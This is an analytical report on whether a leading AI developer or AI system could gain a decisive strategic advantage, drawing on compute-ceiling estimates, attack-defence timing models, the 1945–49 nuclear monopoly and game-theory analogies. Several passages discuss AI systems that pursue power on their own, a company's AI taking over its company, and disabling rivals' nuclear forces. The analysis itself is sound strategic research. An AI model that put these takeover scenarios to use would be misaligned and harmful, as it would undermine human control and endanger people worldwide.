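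Imitation alone also cannot put a follower ahead. A developer that only copies has, at best, what the leader had some months ago. If the leader stops improving, the follower can catch up, but then has nothing left to copy. The Shanghai Jiao Tong researchers warned that relying too heavily on distillation could leave developers dependent on other companies' breakthroughs.

A follower that learns from several models can have a higher average score than any of them. If one model scores 90 in mathematics and 60 in coding, and another scores 60 and 90, a follower that scores 85 in both has a higher average than either model, though it isn't the best at either subject. To become the best at something, it has to add work of its own. Stockfish's developers did this when they trained their chess program on a rival's evaluations and combined what it learned with their own search method.

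## Could a leader win before its rivals catch up?

A leader could win before its rivals catch up if it can disable them while it is still well ahead. A capability ceiling would not protect those rivals, because only developers that reach it become equals. Estimates of physical limits put the ceiling so far above today's systems that the leader would probably have its chance before anyone reached it. It is much less clear whether a lead of a few months would be long enough, or whether any advantage in AI could overcome an opponent's nuclear weapons.

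### The height of the ceiling

Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (March 2025) estimates how much effective compute could still grow before reaching physical limits. For software, it starts from human learning, which takes about 10^24 operations over a lifetime. Forethought assumed that training GPT-6 would take 10^29, so an AI that learned as efficiently as a person would need 100,000 times less compute. Software could probably do better than the brain, because evolution is a blind search and people spend only a small part of their lives in focused study. Forethought allows a further factor of 10^4 to 10^10 for this. The total gain is then 10^9 to 10^15, with a midpoint of 10^12.

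Today's chips perform about 10^13 operations per joule. If the only limit were the minimum energy needed to erase a bit, they could perform about 3 × 10^19, roughly three million times as many, but current kinds of chips could improve only about 200-fold. Developers could also make more chips, up to the limit of the energy supply. AI chips use 0.1% to 0.3% of the world's electricity. Forethought supposes that this share could rise a hundredfold and that solar power on Earth could multiply the energy supply by 3,000, which together would give AI 300,000 times as much energy. Capturing all of the Sun's output would multiply that by another billion.

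| What improves | Possible growth in effective compute |
|---|---|
| Software only | 10^12 |
| Software and chip technology | 10^18 |
| Software, chip technology and chip production, with energy captured on Earth | 10^23 |
| The same, with all the Sun's energy | 10^32 |

Forethought calls this a rough research note and has limited confidence in its methods and conclusions. The software figure is the least certain, with a range spanning a factor of a million. It also depends on a guess about GPT-6, and its midpoint would fall from 10^12 to 10^10 if training that model took only 10^27 operations. The true limits could be higher, because some forms of computing might avoid the minimum energy for erasing bits. Progress could also slow down long before reaching any physical limit.

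Even so, the estimate leaves a lot of room for progress. At the 2.8-fold yearly improvement in algorithms that *Meek Models* uses, a trillionfold gain in software would take 27 years. If AI made software research ten times faster, it would still take almost three years. There is also little reason to expect the ceiling to lie just above human ability. Humans were the first species on Earth able to do science, which doesn't make them the most intelligent species possible. A leader could therefore become far more capable than any human, and seek a decisive advantage, long before a general ceiling held it back.

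Effective compute differs from capability, however. Under the loss law in *Meek Models*, a trillionfold increase in effective compute divides a model's removable loss by only about 72. Some abilities could level off far below the physical limits. If the contest depends on one of them, such as finding flaws in a fixed piece of software, followers might reach its ceiling quite early.

### How self-improvement could magnify a lead

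Bostrom classifies takeoffs by how long they last. According to *Superintelligence 6*, from the same reading group as Grace's notes, a slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one as little as minutes. If a follower is six months behind, the leader would finish a takeoff of a few days before the follower's began. In a takeoff lasting decades, the two would stay at nearly the same level throughout.

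Bostrom also describes a "crossover", the point after which most of the effort that improves an AI comes from the AI itself. Grace observes that before the crossover, most of the improvement comes from the rest of the world, which suggests that the rest of the world is improving at a similar speed. After the crossover, the leader has a source of progress that its rivals don't yet have.

Self-improvement makes a lead much bigger only if capability doubles in much less time than the lag between the rivals. Suppose a leader's AI starts improving its own software and doubles its efficiency in the first six months. A follower starts the same process four months later. The table shows where they are 30 months after the leader started, depending on whether the doublings slow down or speed up.

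| Time each doubling takes | Leader's doublings | Follower's doublings | Leader's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% more than the one before | 3.8 | 3.4 | 1.3 times |
| Same as the one before | 5 | 4.3 | 1.6 times |
| 20% less than the one before | 40 | 9 | About 2 billion times |

Forty doublings are a trillionfold improvement, which is Forethought's estimate of the total improvement possible in software. In the last row, the leader has just reached that ceiling, while the follower's software is only about 500 times as efficient as at the start. The follower reaches the ceiling four months later. The convergence argument is right about the eventual outcome in this scenario, but the follower has to survive those four months, and with one month left it is still about 25 doublings short of the ceiling.

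The last row is not realistic for today's methods, because its final doubling takes less than an hour and developers need months to train a new leading model. If no doubling could take less than a month, the leader would never be more than four doublings, or 16 times, ahead. Changes to the software around a model, such as the tools it uses, take much less time than training. New chips and power stations take longer, and a very capable AI would still have to wait for people or robots to build them.

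Current growth is far too slow to turn a small lead into an overwhelming one, since a lead of three to seven months amounts to only one or two doublings in the length of tasks AI systems can complete. But if the doubling time fell from 3.6 months to two weeks and the lag stayed at four months, the leader's system could complete tasks more than 250 times as long as its rivals' systems could.

*Decisive Economic Advantage*, by Sytsma (2026) of the research organisation RAND, simulates two competing economies, one with a temporary head start in AI. If technology gaps tend to close by themselves and other feedback is weak, the economies return to parity after a six-month head start. If a technology gap instead tends to widen by itself, as it would when better AI speeds up AI research, the same head start leads to rapid divergence.

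Sytsma then ran thousands of simulations with randomly chosen settings. About 20% converged, whether the head start lasted 3 months or 24. A longer head start mainly widened the gap in the runs that diverged. In some runs, the leader's income reached 100 times the follower's within 20 years. Of these, 96% had self-reinforcing technology. Even these runs took about ten years on average to reach that gap.

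The percentages depend on the ranges from which Sytsma drew the settings, so they are not forecasts. For example, technology was self-reinforcing in five-eighths of the range for the setting that controls this. The settings also stay the same for 20 years, so the feedback never weakens the way it would near a ceiling. The simulation is therefore better evidence about how a lead can grow than about whether it eventually disappears.

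### How short a decisive lead could be

A moderate takeoff is the hardest case to judge, since it would last about as long as the leads that companies have. The AI forecaster Kokotajlo (2019) argued in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* that a lead could be decisive even if progress was gradual. Kokotajlo uses "soft takeoff" to mean something like the Industrial Revolution but 10 to 100 times faster.

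For much of history, a 30-year lead in technology was probably not enough to conquer everyone else, but during and after the Industrial Revolution it probably was. Kokotajlo infers that the necessary lead gets shorter as progress speeds up. If progress becomes 10 to 100 times faster, the necessary lead falls from 30 years to between 3 years and 0.3 years (about four months). Leads of four months are common, and the best open-weight models are now about that far behind the frontier.

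Kokotajlo later found a mistake in this argument, which assumed that a leader could keep its lead for the few years a soft takeoff would last. In *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* (DSA stands for decisive strategic advantage), he says he confused a lead measured in secret ideas with a lead measured in time. Suppose a company has 300 secret ideas and the rest of the world discovers 100 a year, so the company is three years ahead. If the rest of the world speeds up tenfold, it needs less than four months to discover those 300. Kokotajlo reckons that a decisive lead at that speed is three years, so the company would now need 3,000 secret ideas.

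The lead shrinks in this way only if most progress is shared. If every company relied entirely on its own discoveries, each would speed up in turn and the lag would stay the same. So a leader benefits most from an acceleration that happens within the company, as it would after Bostrom's crossover. Kokotajlo thinks a single company that did 30% of the strategically relevant research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years would probably gain a decisive advantage. He also expects spying and leaks to speed up less than AI research, which would help the leader keep its secrets, but he isn't sure this would outweigh the effect of shared progress.

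Bostrom argues that even a rival that closely monitors the leader may need months to switch to the leader's approach, which is another reason secrets might matter less than they seem to (recounted in Wu 2022, *Possibilities and Implications of the Multi-AI Competition*, a student dissertation). A reader of Grace's notes objected that a rival with access to the leader's code could run it. That would be true if the rival had stolen the model's weights, but a rival that knew only the method would have to train its own model first.

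Aschenbrenner expects short leads to be decisive because he expects AI to speed up military research enormously. *Situational Awareness* uses the Gulf War of 1991 as an example of what a technological lead of 20 to 30 years can do. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army, but the American-led coalition defeated it in a 100-hour ground war. The coalition lost 292 people and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost 20,000 to 50,000 people and more than 3,000 tanks. Aschenbrenner thinks superintelligence could compress a century of military progress into less than a decade, so that a lead of one to three years would be as decisive as the coalition's was. He considers it plausible that a lead of months would be enough if an intelligence explosion is rapid.

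These figures imply different rates of progress. A century of progress in a decade is ten times the normal speed. At that rate, a lead of 20 to 30 years takes two to three years to build. For a one-year lead to be worth as much, progress would have to be 20 to 30 times as fast as normal, and for a three-month lead, 80 to 120 times. Aschenbrenner's case that a lead of months could be enough therefore relies on a much greater acceleration, or on a new kind of attack that doesn't need decades of military progress, such as superhuman hacking, which he suggests might shut down an opponent's forces.

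Conditions in the Gulf War also favored the side with better weapons. The coalition bombed Iraq for more than five weeks before the ground war, and Iraq had no nuclear weapons. The coalition's advanced weapons were already in service. A leader in AI might have designs for weapons decades ahead of everyone else's but still have to build them, which would give its rivals more time.

### Lag, attack and defence

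A lead is long enough if the leader can finish an attack before the follower can finish a defence. The philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein build a model on this idea, in which the contestants are AI systems that pursue power on their own. An attack is any action that permanently disempowers an opponent that has no defence in place. The model has four quantities:

- the takeoff time T, which each system needs before it can plan and carry out an attack or a defence
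- the lag L between the start of the leader's takeoff and the start of the follower's
- the time A that an attack takes to plan and carry out
- the time D that a defence takes.

The leader can attack at time T + A. The follower starts later, so its defence is ready at L + T + D. The leader prevails if T + A is less than L + T + D. Since T is on both sides, it cancels out, and the condition is

A < L + D.

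The lag therefore gives the leader extra time. If the leader's attack takes ten weeks and the follower's defence takes eight, the follower is safe if both start at the same time, but not if the follower starts three weeks late.

The length of the takeoff, which Bostrom considers very important, makes no difference here because Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein assume the same takeoff time for both systems. A takeoff that is fast compared with the lag could still matter indirectly in their model by making the leader much more capable, which would shorten the time it needs for an attack.

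Nobody knows these times (in days, for example), so Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein also model each one as a bell curve with an average and a standard deviation. If the three times are independent, the leader's average margin is L + D − A, and its variance is the sum of their variances. The first two rows of the table are their examples, and the other two apply the same method with no lag.

| Lag | Attack time | Defence time | Leader's average margin | Chance that one actor prevails |
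|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 6 | 3 | 57 | Almost 100% |
| 15 | 30 | 3 | −12 | 0.3% |
| 0 | 6 | 3 | −3 | 2% |
| 0 | 3 | 6 | 3 | 98% |

(The standard deviation is 3 for both lags above zero and for the attack time of 30, and 1 for all the other attack and defence times.)

With no lag, the condition becomes A < D, so the result depends only on whether attack is faster than defence. In the third row, removing the leader's head start makes a single winner very unlikely. In the last row, attack is faster than defence, and one side almost certainly wins even though the two are exactly level. Convergence therefore removes the advantage of starting early, but if attack is faster than defence, whoever moves first can still win, and both sides may be tempted to move first.

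In the model, a follower can lag by at most A − D and still be safe. A developer four months behind is safe only if an attack takes at least four months longer than a defence. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein tentatively expect that attack could be faster than defence, at least in hacking and when neither side has invested much. If each side finds one flaw in the defender's software, they are unlikely to find the same one, so the attacker has a way in. The balance may shift once the defender has invested enough to find nearly all the flaws. A ceiling would then help the defender, because no attacker, however capable, can use a flaw that has been fixed.

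More rivals make a single winner less likely, since the leader has to satisfy the condition for each of them. If it had an independent 80% chance of disabling each of five rivals, it would have only a 33% chance of disabling them all. It would also have to divide its resources among the attacks.

In a more realistic version of the model, the leader can choose whether to attack. If it values victory at V, a failed attack at F and not attacking at N, it should attack when its chance of success is greater than

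(N − F)/(V − F).

Suppose the leader values a successful attack at V = 100, not attacking at N = 50 and a failed attack at F = 0. Attacking is then worthwhile only if the chance of success is above 50%. If failure is much worse, say F = −900, the chance has to be above 95%. If a failed attack leaves the leader no worse off than not attacking, it should attack however small its chance of success. Penalties for a failed attack, such as retaliation or loss of trade, can therefore protect a follower that has no reliable defence.

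The model covers only one round of attack and defence. A real leader would keep improving and might find a new attack after the follower had blocked the old one. The danger of these later rounds depends partly on how close the two sides are to the capability ceiling. Each new attack should threaten the follower less as both sides approach the ceiling, but a leader far below it might keep finding attacks that the follower could not foresee.

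### The American nuclear monopoly

The United States tested the first atomic bomb in July 1945, and no other country had one until the Soviet Union tested its own in August 1949. This four-year lead was longer than any of the leads that Kokotajlo and Aschenbrenner think could be decisive, but the United States neither took over the world nor stopped the Soviet programme.

The United States may have been able to defeat the Soviet Union while it alone had nuclear weapons, but chose not to. In *My Takeaways From AI 2027*, Scott Alexander writes that the mathematician John von Neumann wanted the United States to attack in 1947, before the Soviet Union had a bomb. Alexander thinks von Neumann's strategic logic was sound and that Americans rejected it because it was monstrous.

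Another explanation is that the advantage was not decisive, though readers of Grace's notes disagreed about this. One thought that the United States could have dominated the world by bombing Soviet cities and quickly replacing the few bombs it had in the first year. Another replied that the Soviet Union had recovered from losing much of its territory, army and industry to Germany in 1941 and 1942, and might have responded to the bombing by overrunning the rest of Europe. Wu also holds that the American lead was too small for dominance, and argues that acquiring the power to resist usually takes less time than acquiring the power to dominate. In Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's terms, defence time would usually be shorter than attack time.

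We cannot tell from the history which explanation is right, because nobody made the attempt. But the history does show that a leader can have a very powerful weapon to itself for years and still let a rival catch up. Under Pimpale's definition, which requires political will as well as ability, the United States did not have a decisive strategic advantage, even if it had the ability.

AI could lead to a different outcome. A lead in AI may grow by itself, whereas an atomic bomb doesn't help anyone design the next one. Using the bomb to stop the Soviet programme would also have meant killing enormous numbers of people. More governments would be willing to attempt the bloodless victory that Alexander imagines. Bostrom adds that an AI acting for itself might not hesitate as a human organisation would. Organisations hold back partly because they have limited ambitions, are unsure of the consequences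 or cannot agree on what to do.

In another respect, a leader in AI would be worse off than the United States was in 1945, because several of today's great powers could retaliate with nuclear weapons and the Soviet Union then could not. The leader would have to neutralize those weapons before any rival decided to use them.

### Does intelligence win wars quickly?

Even a very capable AI might not bring quick victories. In *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence*, the political scientist Weisiger (2025) expects AI at or beyond human level to give its owner real military advantages, but smaller ones than people imagine. He argues that opponents in war learn to be unpredictable, so even a perfect intelligence would lose a significant share of the time. Germany's defeat of France in 1940 depended on deceiving the French and British about where the main attack would come. If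 they had recognised the deception in time, they might have cut off and encircled the attacking army. An AI could have found the best plan available, but that plan could still have failed.

How far this argument goes depends on what kind of game war resembles. In rock-paper-scissors, a player who chooses at random breaks even on average, however clever the opponent. In chess, even the best humans lose to the program Stockfish when they play unpredictably. War has elements of both, since commanders can hide their intentions but also have to solve hard planning and supply problems, and a superhuman AI might be much better at solving those.

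Weisiger also doubts that greater speed would be decisive. Modern firepower destroys forces that gather in one place, and armies that spread out, hide and give up territory to gain time are very hard to break through. The attacker would keep losing equipment, so how fast its factories could replace it would limit what its AI could achieve. In cyberspace, defenders can keep their most important systems disconnected from outside networks. Weisiger notes that even Russia, which has every reason to use all its hacking skill against Ukraine, has not disabled Ukrainian society.

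He also draws a lesson from Ukraine, where every new weapon has led to a countermeasure. As drones became more important, both sides developed ways to jam them and put up nets to stop them. This is good evidence about opponents who innovate at similar speeds, but weaker evidence about a contest in which one side makes ten years of progress in one year, as Aschenbrenner expects, because the slower side might still be developing a response to the leader's first weapon when the leader introduced its fifth.

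Weisiger and Aschenbrenner disagree most sharply about nuclear weapons. Weisiger thinks these weapons will remain easier to hide than to find, and easier to launch than to stop. Even one that got through could do intolerable damage, so he finds it almost impossible to imagine rational leaders trying to destroy a rival's arsenal. Aschenbrenner expects superintelligence to reverse both advantages. Better sensors could locate the quietest submarines, swarms of mouse-sized drones could sabotage weapons in secret, and robot factories could produce thousands of interceptors for every missile.

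The leader would need to be extremely reliable. Suppose a rival has 300 nuclear weapons and each attempt to disable one succeeds or fails independently of the others.

| Chance of disabling each weapon | Chance of disabling all 300 |
|---|---|
| 99% | 5% |
| 99.9% | 74% |
| 99.99% | 97% |

The leader's chances of disabling each weapon might not be independent. A flaw in the rival's command system could let the leader disable every weapon at once, while a mistaken assumption could make the whole attack fail. The leader could not rehearse against the real arsenal, so it would have trouble knowing whether its chance of success was 74% or 97%. A system that had secretly made decades of progress would face the same problem, because it would never have used its new weapons against a real opponent.

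But nuclear weapons protect states, and the leaders in AI are mostly companies. Two American companies cannot deter each other with missiles, and rely on their government to keep them from attacking each other. Kokotajlo worries more that a company would gain control of the US government from within, through lobbying and activism that AI had made far more effective, than that it would fight a war against the United States. He usually imagines that the company's own AI systems would have taken over the company first.

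## Does equal skill produce a draw outside board games?

Outside board games, equal skill usually gives rivals equal chances of winning rather than a draw. Two people tossing a coin are perfectly matched, yet every toss has a winner. The convergence argument assumes that roughly equal AI systems cannot defeat one another, which equal chances of winning do not guarantee.

Six features of chess help equal players to draw:

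- The rules allow a draw.
- Both players see the whole board.
- Both start with the same pieces.
- They take turns, so a quicker player cannot move twice.
- Every game starts afresh, whoever won the last one.
- Neither player can change the rules.

Companies and states often compete without these features. Other games and contests lack one or another of them, which helps show how much each feature contributes.

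### Games that cannot end in a draw

In Go, two players place stones on a grid, and whoever controls more of the board wins. Black has an advantage from moving first, so White gets extra points, called komi. As antti (2020) explains in *Is ‘fair’ komi necessarily an integer?*, the fair komi, at which two perfect players would draw, is probably 7 points under Chinese rules. But tournaments need winners, so they use a komi such as 6.5 or 7.5. The score on the board is always a whole number, so the half point rules out a tie. If 7 is fair, a perfect White wins every game at 7.5 and a perfect Black wins every game at 6.5. (Under Japanese rules, a game can also end without a result if the players keep repeating the same captures.)

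Nobody has proved that fair komi is 7 points on a full-size board. The evidence is better for small boards, where the Go program KataGo has explored the openings in great depth. KataGo's opening books put fair komi at 9 points on a 7×7 board, and its developers suspect, but have not proved, that most of the main lines of play in those books are perfect.

The half point has little effect on players who are far from perfect, but it matters more as players improve. According to a reply in the forum thread *Analyze mode win percentage doesn't start at 50% for even games?*, most Go programs estimate White's chances at the usual tournament komi as only slightly above 50%, because mistakes on a full-size board are almost inevitable.

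Hex can't end in a draw, even without a half point to break ties. On a full board, if one player's tokens don't connect that player's two sides, the opponent's tokens must connect the other two. The first player can force a win, so many players make the game fairer by letting the second player swap sides after the first move. But if both play perfectly, the second player then always wins, because they can choose the better side.

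Whether companies or states can draw depends largely on whether they can divide what they are competing for. Two companies with equally good products can each sell to half the customers, and two equally strong armies can leave a border where it is. Weisiger expects advanced AI to make well-supplied defensive positions even harder to capture, which would make military stalemates more likely. But a government may award a contract to only one bidder, and a presidential election has only one winner.

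### Hidden information and luck

Poker players cannot see each other's cards, and chance decides which cards they get. In *AIVAT*, Burch, Schmid and colleagues (2016) had a poker strategy play a million hands against an identical copy of itself, with each copy starting every hand with 200 chips. The expected result was zero, but results had a standard deviation of about 26 chips per hand. By the end, one copy was about 38,700 chips ahead, purely by luck.

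Luck can also hide a real difference in skill. Players measure winnings in big blinds, the larger of two compulsory opening bets. A strong professional wins about 5 big blinds per hundred hands (Provost, Ilenic and colleagues, 2026, *GTO Wizard Benchmark*). With the swings that Burch and colleagues measured (26 chips, or 13 big blinds), a player with that advantage would still be behind after 10,000 hands about 35% of the time.

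A 2015 poker match had this problem. Four professionals beat the program Claudico by more than 9 big blinds per hundred hands, which is a huge margin. Burch and colleagues note that even after 80,000 hands, the result was only on the edge of statistical significance.

Hidden information also makes it harder to tell whether two players are equal. Someone who always plays rock in rock-paper-scissors breaks even against an opponent who chooses at random, but loses every round to one who notices the habit. Provost and colleagues tested language models against a near-perfect poker program that doesn't adapt to its opponents, so the scores don't show how much a model would lose by being predictable. The best model, GPT-5.3, was quite predictable. In one common situation it re-raised with only its very best hands, so an observant opponent could tell what it was holding. One system could therefore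 beat another that has the same score on this test.

Companies and states are more like poker players than chess players because they keep research, plans and weapons secret. Weisiger sees a significant risk that a military AI, especially when first deployed, would have blind spots that opponents could find and exploit. A rival with equal average ability could still win by finding a blind spot first.

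### Chess with missing pieces

Handicap games, in which one side starts without some of its pieces, show how far skill can make up for a material disadvantage. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025) describes slow games between strong human players and a version of Leela trained to play with missing pieces. Leela started 31 games without a rook, winning 18, drawing eight and losing five. The players' average rating was 2166. Larry Kaufman, a grandmaster who helps run the project, estimates that in slow chess a human would need a rating of about 2400 to play Leela evenly when it gives up a rook, and about 2600 when it gives up a knight.

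The human players did much worse with less time. Leela's results without a rook corresponded to a rating of 2321 in the slow games, but 2909 in blitz games against leading grandmasters. Kaufman's *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela* reports that Hikaru Nakamura, one of the world's best blitz players, lost one blitz match 14–2 with an extra knight and another 9.5–4.5 with an extra rook.

Leela can even give up its queen for a knight. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026) describes a $300 prize for the first titled player to beat it over 30 blitz games on those terms. Several grandmasters failed before Jeffery Xiong, one of the strongest blitz players in the world, won by 20 games to 14.

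Leela wins these games because its opponents make mistakes. Kaufman says winning with an extra rook took near-perfect play, and no human in Jerusalem won a game with an accuracy score below 97%. Against an equally strong program, Leela would almost certainly lose them. On Kaufman's rough scale, where a particular pawn is worth 1, a knight is worth about 3 and a rook about 4. In the TCEC superfinals, an advantage of about one unit is on the edge between a win and a draw.

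One experiment gives a reason to doubt that every small handicap matters more near the ceiling. In *Allowing Differently Strong Chess Players to Play at An Equal Level*, Hintze had copies of Stockfish play each other with 20 search depths and 21 handicaps, including none. Removing a piece generally lowered a copy's rating less if the copy searched more deeply. One reason may be that stronger copies were better at saving a draw. Hintze warns that converting the results into ratings took many steps that could have introduced errors. The finding also doesn't suggest that a perfect player could start without a rook and still avoid losing to another perfect player.

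Companies and states rarely start with equal resources, such as money and computing power. As their AI systems approach a shared ceiling, the side with fewer resources has less chance of making up the difference through greater skill.

### Competing without taking turns

A chess player who decides on a move in one second still has to wait for the opponent, but on most stock exchanges the first order to arrive gets the trade. If news raises the price of one investment that tracks the American stock market, another that tracks the same market should rise too. For a few thousandths of a second, that other investment may still be for sale at the old price, and the fastest trader can buy it for an almost certain profit.

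*The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race* (Budish, Cramton and Shim, 2015) studied these opportunities using exchange records accurate to the millisecond. Between 2005 and 2011, their median duration fell from 97 milliseconds to 7, but the profit from each stayed the same, according to the Federal Reserve Bank of Richmond. Traders had become much faster, but they kept racing because one of them would still be first. One company reportedly spent $300 million on a cable between Chicago and New York that cut a message's round trip from 16 milliseconds to 13, according to the University of Chicago Booth School of Business.

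Later data show that the differences have become very small. Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill (2021), in *Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading "Arms Race"*, used messages from the London stock market that record failed attempts to trade, so they could see who lost each race as well as who won. Races most often lasted 5 to 10 millionths of a second and accounted for about a fifth of trading volume. An average race was worth very little, but Aquilina and colleagues estimate that the total at stake in these races across the world's stock markets is about $5 billion a year.

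Six firms accounted for more than 80% of the wins and losses, so no single firm wins every race, even though the winner of each race takes the whole prize. A tiny advantage can therefore decide one race without giving the firm that has it the entire market.

Budish and colleagues propose to make ties possible by having exchanges collect orders for, say, a tenth of a second and then process them together in an auction. Traders would then compete on price. A trader three milliseconds faster than a rival would gain from its speed only if news arrived in the last three milliseconds before the rival's cut-off, or about 3% of the time, whereas under the present rules it wins every time. The rules therefore change how much a small lead is worth, even when the traders' skill stays the same.

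Companies and states don't have to wait for each other either. A company can release a product, or a state can move its forces, while its rival is still deciding what to do.

### When a vanishing gap wins everything

Baseball is an example of people converging as they approach the limits of human performance. A player's batting average is the share of official attempts that produce a hit. No regular player in the American or National League has finished a season above .400 since Ted Williams hit .406 in 1941. The palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould argued that this was because the spread between players had narrowed, not because batters had become worse. He attributed the steady overall average, near .260, to pitching and fielding improving along with batting. The standard deviation of batting averages fell from about .037 in the 1910s to about .032 in the 1970s.

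But the best players still stood out. Ty Cobb's .420 in 1911 was about 4.2 standard deviations above the average for that decade, and George Brett's .390 in 1980 was about 4.1 above the average for the 1970s. Convergence made a great player's lead smaller in absolute terms, but someone still wins the batting title every year.

A prize for finishing first is a positional reward, which depends on a competitor's rank rather than on how well it performs. Fogelson and colleagues give the example of a government contract that goes to whichever AI model scores highest on some measure. Even if the measure has a maximum and every model approaches it, the model trained with the most computing power may always be slightly ahead and win every contract. Their proof that rivals' scores converge when a measure has a maximum therefore doesn't apply to positional rewards. A developer that knows this has a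 reason to keep racing even when its rivals are very close.

Chance weakens the effect when gaps are small. Suppose the government tests two models, and the difference between their scores varies by chance with a standard deviation of 5 points. The table shows how often the better model wins.

| True lead in points | No luck | One test | Average of 100 tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100% | 98% | Almost 100% |
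| 5 | 100% | 84% | Almost 100% |
| 1 | 100% | 58% | 98% |
| 0.1 | 100% | 51% | 58% |

In a single contest, the leader's advantage almost disappears as the gap shrinks. Fogelson and colleagues acknowledge this, and suggest using win rates to measure the expected reward when performance doesn't fully determine rank. But a lead that hardly affects one contest can decide a long series. The advantage also depends on whether luck shrinks along with the gap. In trading, differences of a few millionths of a second still matter because exchanges can sequence orders that precisely.

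Chance doesn't produce a draw either. If the two models are exactly equal, each has a 50% chance of winning the contract, and one of them gets all of it.

### When winners keep their gains

Chess players start each game with a full set of pieces, whereas a company can spend the profits from one product on developing the next. Rivals that began equal can therefore become unequal. Suppose two players each have 100 chips and bet one chip at a time on a fair coin. Neither is more skilful, but if they keep playing, one will eventually have all 200 chips, after 10,000 tosses on average. If each player went back to 100 chips after every toss, neither could run out.

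Losses in real competition are usually less final. Investors can give a losing company more money, allies can rearm a losing state, and a follower can copy the leader's methods. But an early win may also improve the winner's chances in the next round, so one side can pull ahead much faster than it would if each round were a coin toss. We can learn little about either possibility from a long run of draws in chess, because the players start every game with equal pieces, whatever the result of the last one.

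### Persuasion, cyber defence and discovery

If two candidates use equally persuasive AI systems and each system persuades 3% of voters, the effects cancel out, as equal skill does in chess. But the election still has a winner. If voters are otherwise evenly divided, a system that persuades an extra 0.1% of them decides the result.

Persuasion may have a fairly low ceiling, so rival systems could plausibly converge. Weisiger doubts that any message, however well written, could convince people to act against their core interests, and adds that people may resist more strongly if they think a message is AI propaganda. But even if every campaign reached the ceiling, elections would not end in draws.

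Defending a fixed piece of software is much closer to chess, since repairing every flaw produces a stalemate. The stalemate isn't equal for both sides, though, because a defender that keeps everyone out has achieved everything it wanted.

Defenders seldom have such a fixed target, because companies keep changing their software and each change can add new flaws. Attackers can also try repeatedly. If a defence stops 99.9% of attempts, an attacker that makes 1,000 independent attempts has a 63% chance of getting in at least once. Fogelson and colleagues also point out that attack and defence may depend on different abilities. One model might be better at finding flaws and another at repairing them, so two models with equal overall scores might not reach a stalemate.

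Scientific discovery is less like chess, since both sides can gain from the same result. When Anthropic and OpenAI released proofs of VP ≠ VNP on the same day, both companies could still use what they had learned. Rivals can also share credit or discover different things. A patent is closer to the trading race, because most countries give it to the first applicant. A company that makes the same discovery a day later may be unable to sell products based on it.

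### Changing the game

Even a true ceiling applies only to a particular game. The organisers of TCEC, a computer chess championship, brought back decisive games by starting from unbalanced positions, without weakening the programs. Baseball's major leagues also changed their rules after pitchers dominated the 1968 season, lowering the pitcher's mound and shrinking the strike zone.

Players cannot make changes like these in the middle of a game, but companies and states often can. Light travels through glass fibre at about two-thirds of its speed in air, so a message needs about 13 milliseconds for a round trip on the 825-mile cable between Chicago and New York. The cable was already close to the limit for its route. Trading firms got around this limit, which applied only to fibre, by sending signals through the air between microwave towers, which takes about 9 milliseconds over the same distance.

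New tasks can renew a lead in the same way. Suppose a new kind of task becomes important every year, and followers need four months to match the leader at it. Every gap closes, but the leader is ahead on the newest task for a third of the time. SemiAnalysis found similar cycles among language models.

This pattern depends on each task having a separate ceiling that developers reach at different times. If two systems had reached a ceiling on general capability, they would be equally good at a new task from the day it appeared. The system that started first could still win its owner a patent or a contract, but that lead would come from the owner's timing or choice of task.

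## If skill is equal, do resources decide?

Two developers with equally good AI models can still have very unequal power. A developer with 50% more chips than its rival can run 50% more copies of its model, or run the same number faster. It may also have more factories, energy and weapons for those copies to use.

How much extra resources help depends on the contest. A thousand copies of a perfect checkers program can do no better than draw with a single copy, but a thousand copies looking for flaws in a rival's software will search it much faster than one could.

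### The contest formula

Economists have a standard formula for such contests. If side 1 commits resources R1 and side 2 commits R2, side 1 wins with probability

R1^m / (R1^m + R2^m).

Jia, Skaperdas and Vaidya survey these formulas and sort the theoretical arguments for them into four types, all of which can lead to this formula. Hirshleifer (1989), in *Conflict and rent-seeking success functions*, calls m the "mass effect parameter". It measures how strongly an advantage in resources affects the result. The table shows the larger side's chances when resources are split 60 to 40.

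| m | Larger side's chance of winning |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 55% |
| 1 | 60% |
| 2 | 69% |
| 5 | 88% |
| Infinite | 100% |

When m is 1, each side's chance of winning equals its share of the resources. The last row matches the Lanchester equations, a combat model from the First World War in which the larger force always wins if the two are equally effective.

Elo ratings use the same formula, with R^m as a player's strength. The exponents Neumann and Gros found for training compute in board games, from 0.55 to about 1.3, are therefore values of m. No comparable measurement exists for companies or states competing with advanced AI.

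Hirshleifer also proposes a formula that depends on the difference between the two sides' resources instead of their ratio:

1 / (1 + e^(−k(R1 − R2))).

Under the difference formula with k at 0.04, a side with 60 units against 40 has a 69% chance of winning. If both sides grow tenfold, to 600 and 400, its chance rises to 99.97%, whereas under the ratio formula this growth doesn't change its chance. The choice of formula therefore determines whether a constant 3-to-2 advantage becomes more decisive as AI makes both economies larger. Hirshleifer expects the ratio formula to fit clashes on an open battlefield with full information, and the difference formula to fit conflicts in which the losers have refuges and the winners get tired or distracted.

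Both formulas count only the resources that a side commits. A country that commits half of its 60 units against an opponent's 40 has a 36% chance of winning if m is 2. In one of Hirshleifer's examples, two sides are equally effective, but one values the prize at 400 and the other at 100. Under the difference formula, the side that values the prize more commits about 66 units and takes 93% of it, while the other commits nothing.

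### Can everyone keep their share?

If equal skill lets each side keep its share of the world's resources, a weaker power has less to fear from a stronger one. In *The strategy-stealing assumption*, Paul Christiano (2019) used a similar idea as a working assumption, which he did not claim to have established. He assumed that for any strategy an AI with its own goals could use to influence the long-run future, a group of people with similar resources could use an analogous strategy to gain similar influence.

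Suppose such an AI controls 1% of the world's resources, and people with equally capable AI systems control the rest. Those people could divide into 99 groups, each with as many resources as the AI, and every group could copy the AI's strategy. If the groups do as well as the AI on average, the AI still ends up with 1%.

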